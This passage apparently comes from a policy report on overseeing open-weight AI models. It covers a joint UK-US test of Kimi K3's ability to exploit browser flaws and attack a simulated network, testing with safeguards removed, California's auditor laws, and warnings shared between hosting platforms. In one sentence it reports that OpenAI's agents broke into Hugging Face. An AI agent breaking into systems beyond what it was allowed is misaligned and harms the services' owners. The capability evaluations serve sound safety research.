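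The best example of shared testing is the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. One part used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asks it to turn them into attacks. The other part was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. NIST published these results:

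| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model a month earlier, had reached only step 11 on average. Kimi K3's one complete attack shows it could sometimes break into a small, badly defended network by itself once someone gave it a way in. The attack doesn't show that the model could beat a bank's security team, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

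The institutes published the assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing Kimi K3's weights. That was much better timing than for GLM-5.2, which had been public for three weeks. However, the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited the institutes to a few tests, and neither could have made the company delay the release if the results had been alarming.

Government testers also leave out the most important check for open-weight models, which is testing them with their safeguards removed. CAISI did not do this for GLM-5.2, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Retraining each model for misuse before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would be the most useful addition to the institutes' work.

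### Standards and incident reports

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, writes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. International bodies do similar work, and one joint committee has published more than 20 AI standards. A standard becomes binding when a law or contract adopts it. Hadfield and Freedman give the example of American fire codes, which a private association writes and state fire marshals turn into law. The EU's Code of Practice is somewhere between voluntary and binding.

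None of this has yet produced an agreed test for open-weight models. A developer can call a model "tested" whether it counted how often the model refuses harmful requests or spent weeks trying to retrain it for misuse. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, recommends that developers and open-source communities address a related gap by working together on rules for disclosing risks and prohibiting uses.

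Incident reporting has firmer legal backing. California's SB 53 set up a channel for companies and members of the public to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Reporting is mandatory only for developers. The state's first anonymised summary of the reports is not due until 2027, so little is publicly known about what has been reported.

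The law's definition of an incident fits open weights badly. It covers death or injury caused by unauthorised access to a model's weights or unauthorised modification of them, but a licence such as Apache 2.0 authorises everyone to modify the weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but a ransomware attack that closed one hospital for a week would probably be too small to count. The EU's reporting duty applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

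### Who warns the hosts?

Hosting platforms mostly learn about harmful derivatives from their users, and occasionally from a regulator, as when Australia's eSafety Commissioner wrote to GitHub. No public body appears to keep a list of dangerous derivatives and send it to every host.

Executive Order 14409 set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse that governments and companies could build on. The law firm Alston & Bird describes it as a step toward coordinated handling of software vulnerabilities, with voluntary participation. If GLM-5.3 found a flaw in a hospital's software, the clearinghouse could help get it fixed. But the clearinghouse seems meant to track flaws, not the models that find or exploit them.

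### How California plans to use private verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws on private checks of AI (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 lets the state recognise expert verifiers, and AB 1405 regulates anyone who sells certain kinds of AI audit. Both laws cover open-weight models without mentioning them.

The text of SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets out how an auditor becomes an "independent verification organization":

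1. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency develops the criteria, with advice from working groups that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.
2. An auditor applies and describes its qualifications and the tests it proposes to use.
3. The agency considers whether the auditor can assess AI risks, has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it will assess.
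4. Once designated, the verifier reports every year on its methods, and on any changes in its funding or management that affect its independence.
5. The agency can suspend or end the designation for reasons such as misleading statements, conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity.

The 2028 deadline applies to the criteria and procedures, so the first designations could come later.

AB 1405 requires the same agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework it published under SB 53 seems to qualify. A test of what an open-weight model can do after malicious retraining might not qualify, because no California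 law requires that test.

AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to tell its client what it examined, what it found and what it could not examine, and to keep its records for ten years. However, AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so a developer could receive an alarming audit, keep it private and publish the weights anyway. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general.

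### What an audit changes in court

SB 813 lets companies choose whether to hire a verifier. Its main legal effect is on lawsuits over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI system. If an auditor worked to a standard identified under the law, the audit is relevant to the case but doesn't decide it.

In the earlier health app example, the start-up could tell the court that a verifier had examined its app. The woman with liver damage could answer that the verifier never asked about painkillers, and a jury could still find the start-up negligent.

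An early draft of California's SB 813 would have helped developers much more, because courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Hadfield and Freedman describe a similar bill in Ohio. California was right to drop the presumption, at least for open weights, because a certificate applies to the model the verifier saw, and the harm may come from a derivative made later.

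For now, other laws have to create the demand for audits. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first American law requiring outside audits of large developers, according to MLex (2026). California's SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits nationally and override some state laws, but it had not advanced by September.

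### The software industry's objection

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813 in a letter two weeks before it became law. It argued that California was choosing verifiers before deciding which uses of AI needed verification, and that a separate state system could diverge from international standards. It also objected that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for verifiers and doesn't require independent validation of their methods.

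The complaint about qualifications is the strongest. SB 813 lists what the agency should consider but lets it decide how qualified an auditor must be. If the agency sets a low standard, a weak auditor will be able to advertise a state designation. The argument about timing is less convincing, because Illinois already requires audits and somebody has to decide who is qualified to do them.

The association also warned that companies would feel pressure to buy audits as a defence against lawsuits. That is probably true, and supporters of the law may consider it a benefit. But SB 813 doesn't explain who formally "identifies" a standard, so a company can't yet know which audit would help it in court. The association asked the legislature to prevent plaintiffs from using the lack of an audit as proof of negligence. The final text gives companies only part of that protection, in that they can't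 be held liable solely for failing to meet a standard.

OpenAI is a member of the association but supported both laws, as did Anthropic. Both companies would prefer a single federal system.

### Three attempts to divide the work

The Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* gives the most detailed division of roles for open models. It assigns 15 measures to developers, modifiers, hosting platforms and companies that build applications. The paper came out of an April 2024 workshop that the Partnership, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, held with GitHub.

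Its example is fake intimate images. Developers screen the training data, and both developers and modifiers add filters. Hosts remove models tailored to make such images. Application companies detect abuse and let users report it. This division is sensible because each group acts on something it controls. It also accounts for hosts that run models on their own machines, which can monitor use much as application companies do.

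Ten of the 15 measures aim to prevent harm, three to respond to it, and only two to detect it. The list was the initial consensus of one workshop, so a host that ignores its share faces no penalty. The Partnership on AI itself warns that responsibilities can be neglected when so many groups are involved.

The Open Secure AI Alliance of July 2026 is an industry alliance, so its members can exchange technical details faster than a government can write a rule. But it can make demands only of its members, and people who modify models anonymously and small foreign hosts don't have to join.

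NIST's AI 800-4, a March 2026 report on monitoring deployed systems, addresses the stage that the Partnership on AI's list covers least. Monitoring is practical for deployers and for cloud operators that run models for customers, but not when a criminal runs a model on a laptop. The report also creates no legal duties, so none of the three efforts can make an unwilling company do its part.

### Vulnerability records and image hashes

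Security teams already share warnings about software flaws through a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which has given each known flaw its own number since 1999. With that number, a researcher in Japan and a hospital in Ohio can be sure they are discussing the same flaw, and a scanning program can check whether the hospital's software has it. A similar numbering system would help with open-weight models, because people often rename derivatives and copies.

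The comparison with software flaws fails when it comes to repairs. A software company usually wants to fix a flaw in its product, and customers can use a CVE record to find out which version to install. But a model trained to write ransomware is working as its maker intended, so there will be no corrected version. A public record would also help criminals find the model. The CVE catalogue also shows the risk of depending on American government money, since its funding nearly ran out in April 2025.

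Platforms use a different system for images of child sexual abuse. Trained staff at organisations such as America's National Center for Missing & Exploited Children confirm that an image is illegal, compute a hash (a short code derived from the file) and add it to a list. A platform can compare the hash of each new upload with the list and block matches without anyone looking at the picture again. Some hashing methods can still match an image after someone has resized it.

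A list of ordinary hashes would identify exact copies of a harmful model. But compressing the model changes almost every number in the file, and therefore its hash. Each of the 8,164 compressed copies in the 10a Labs study would need its own entry, and an uploader could evade the list by changing one weight out of billions. A looser comparison could show that two files came from the same parent model, but it would also match thousands of harmless derivatives.

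People also agree much less about models than about abuse images. Almost every country bans the images, and American law requires platforms to report any they find, but many models without safeguards have lawful uses. A shared list would therefore need to record why each model was listed, who had checked the evidence and how the uploader could challenge the listing.

### One harmful derivative, from discovery to response

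Suppose someone retrains a Chinese open-weight model to plan ransomware attacks and uploads it to Hugging Face under an innocent name. A redistributor makes three compressed copies, and one reaches Ollama. A criminal uses a copy to steal and lock the records of 40,000 patients at a hospital in Ohio. The hospital hires a security firm, which finds the model on a server the attacker had rented.

Under the rules of December 2026, a good response would go roughly like this:

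| Step | Does anyone have to take it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The security firm traces the model and reports it to Hugging Face | **Nobody** |
| 2. The hospital reports the breach to the federal health department | Yes, the hospital, within 60 days |
| 3. Hugging Face examines the model and removes it | Not under US law; perhaps under EU law, if a valid notice shows that the model is illegal there |
| 4. Hugging Face finds and removes the compressed copies | **Nobody**, unless someone reports those too and EU law applies |
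| 5. Hugging Face warns Ollama and other hosts | **Nobody** |
| 6. Someone tells the original developer | **Nobody** |
| 7. The developer reports the incident to a regulator | Probably not in California; perhaps in the EU, if its model has systemic risk |
| 8. Cloud operators check whether they are running a copy | **Nobody** |
| 9. A government institute tests the derivative and publishes a warning | **Nobody** |

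Only the hospital, as the victim, is certain to have a legal duty to report the attack, and its report doesn't have to name the model. The security firm may have good reasons to stay quiet, since its client may not want publicity and the police may ask it not to alert the attacker. If the firm does report the model to Hugging Face, Hugging Face will probably remove the page, but the copy on Ollama may stay up for months because nobody at Ollama knows about it.

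Step 5 would be the easiest to make compulsory. A law could require any large host that removes a model for serious criminal misuse to send other large hosts the file's hash, a list of known copies and a short explanation within 72 hours. Hugging Face and Ollama are easy to identify and able to comply, and a regulator could compare a host's removal records with the warnings it sent. A fine for each missing warning would cost the host more than sending one. The duty would make the model harder for other criminals to find, though it wouldn't recover the copy the first criminal already has.

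Step 1 is a worse candidate for a legal duty. If the law punished researchers for failing to report harmful models, some would stop looking for them.

### Capture and auditors' conflicts of interest

A regulator or tester is captured when it starts to serve the companies or politicians it depends on instead of the public. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that a White House office had recently asked officials at CAISSI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally. The request doesn't prove that anyone changed a test result, but CAISSI's assessments of Chinese models affect trade policy, and its assessments of American models affect companies that the White House wants as partners. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that in September the vice president had praised working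 with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Joint testing is a partial remedy, because American officials would find it harder to suppress a result that their British colleagues also had. Open-weight models offer extra protection, because if CAISI publishes its methods, any university that can afford the chips can download the same weights and repeat the tests.

Private verifiers have conflicts of interest too. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. Its conclusions may well be right, but it could hardly have worked on that scale if OpenAI had refused access.

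Supporters of verification have interests of their own. Freedman runs Fathom, which *SB 813* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2026) lists as the source of the California bill.

California forbids verifiers from accepting fees that depend on the result of an assessment, and AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a client during an audit. The legislature dropped a proposed rule that would have made auditors wait 12 months after the audit before taking such a job. Neither law covers repeat business. If one of a verifier's five equally large clients leaves after a harsh report, the verifier loses a fifth of its income even though no one has broken a rule.

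Good evidence supports a stronger remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. Economists ran an experiment, published in 2013, that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and spot-checked their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories cut their pollution. California could copy this by charging developers a levy and assigning the verifiers itself. Testing an AI model requires more judgement than measuring pollution, so the spot checks would be harder, but a second verifier could rerun a sample of the tests.

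### Paying for warnings and protecting those who send them

A company that investigates a harmful derivative pays the whole cost, while every other host shares the benefit. Suppose an investigation costs $60,000 and saves each of 20 hosts $5,000. The investigation is worth $100,000 in total, but no single host has a reason to spend $60,000 to save $5,000, so each would rather wait for another to do the work.

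An alliance can reduce this free riding by sharing warnings only with members who contribute. But that would leave out small hosts, where a model removed from the large ones is likely to move. It would be better if governments or a levy on the largest companies paid for investigations and every host received the warnings free.

Sending a warning can also be legally risky. If Hugging Face wrongly told other hosts that a student's model was ransomware, the student could sue for defamation. Sharing the student's account details might break privacy law. If several large hosts agreed to block the same uploader, the uploader could accuse them of an illegal boycott under competition law. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to delete the model without telling anyone.

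The American Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already shields companies that share information about cyber threats in the ways it prescribes, and includes an antitrust exemption. A hash of a ransomware model might count as cyber threat information, but a hash of a model that makes fake nudes almost certainly would not. The law also expired in September 2025, and Congress at first revived it only temporarily, which makes it a poor basis for a permanent system.

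A new safe harbour could protect hosts, researchers and developers who in good faith share a model's hash and the evidence against it. It shouldn't protect people who share names unnecessarily or keep repeating a claim they know is false. Any long list of flagged models would contain errors, so whoever sends a warning should have to notify the uploader, unless the police ask for a delay. The sender should also have to pass any correction to everyone who received the original warning.
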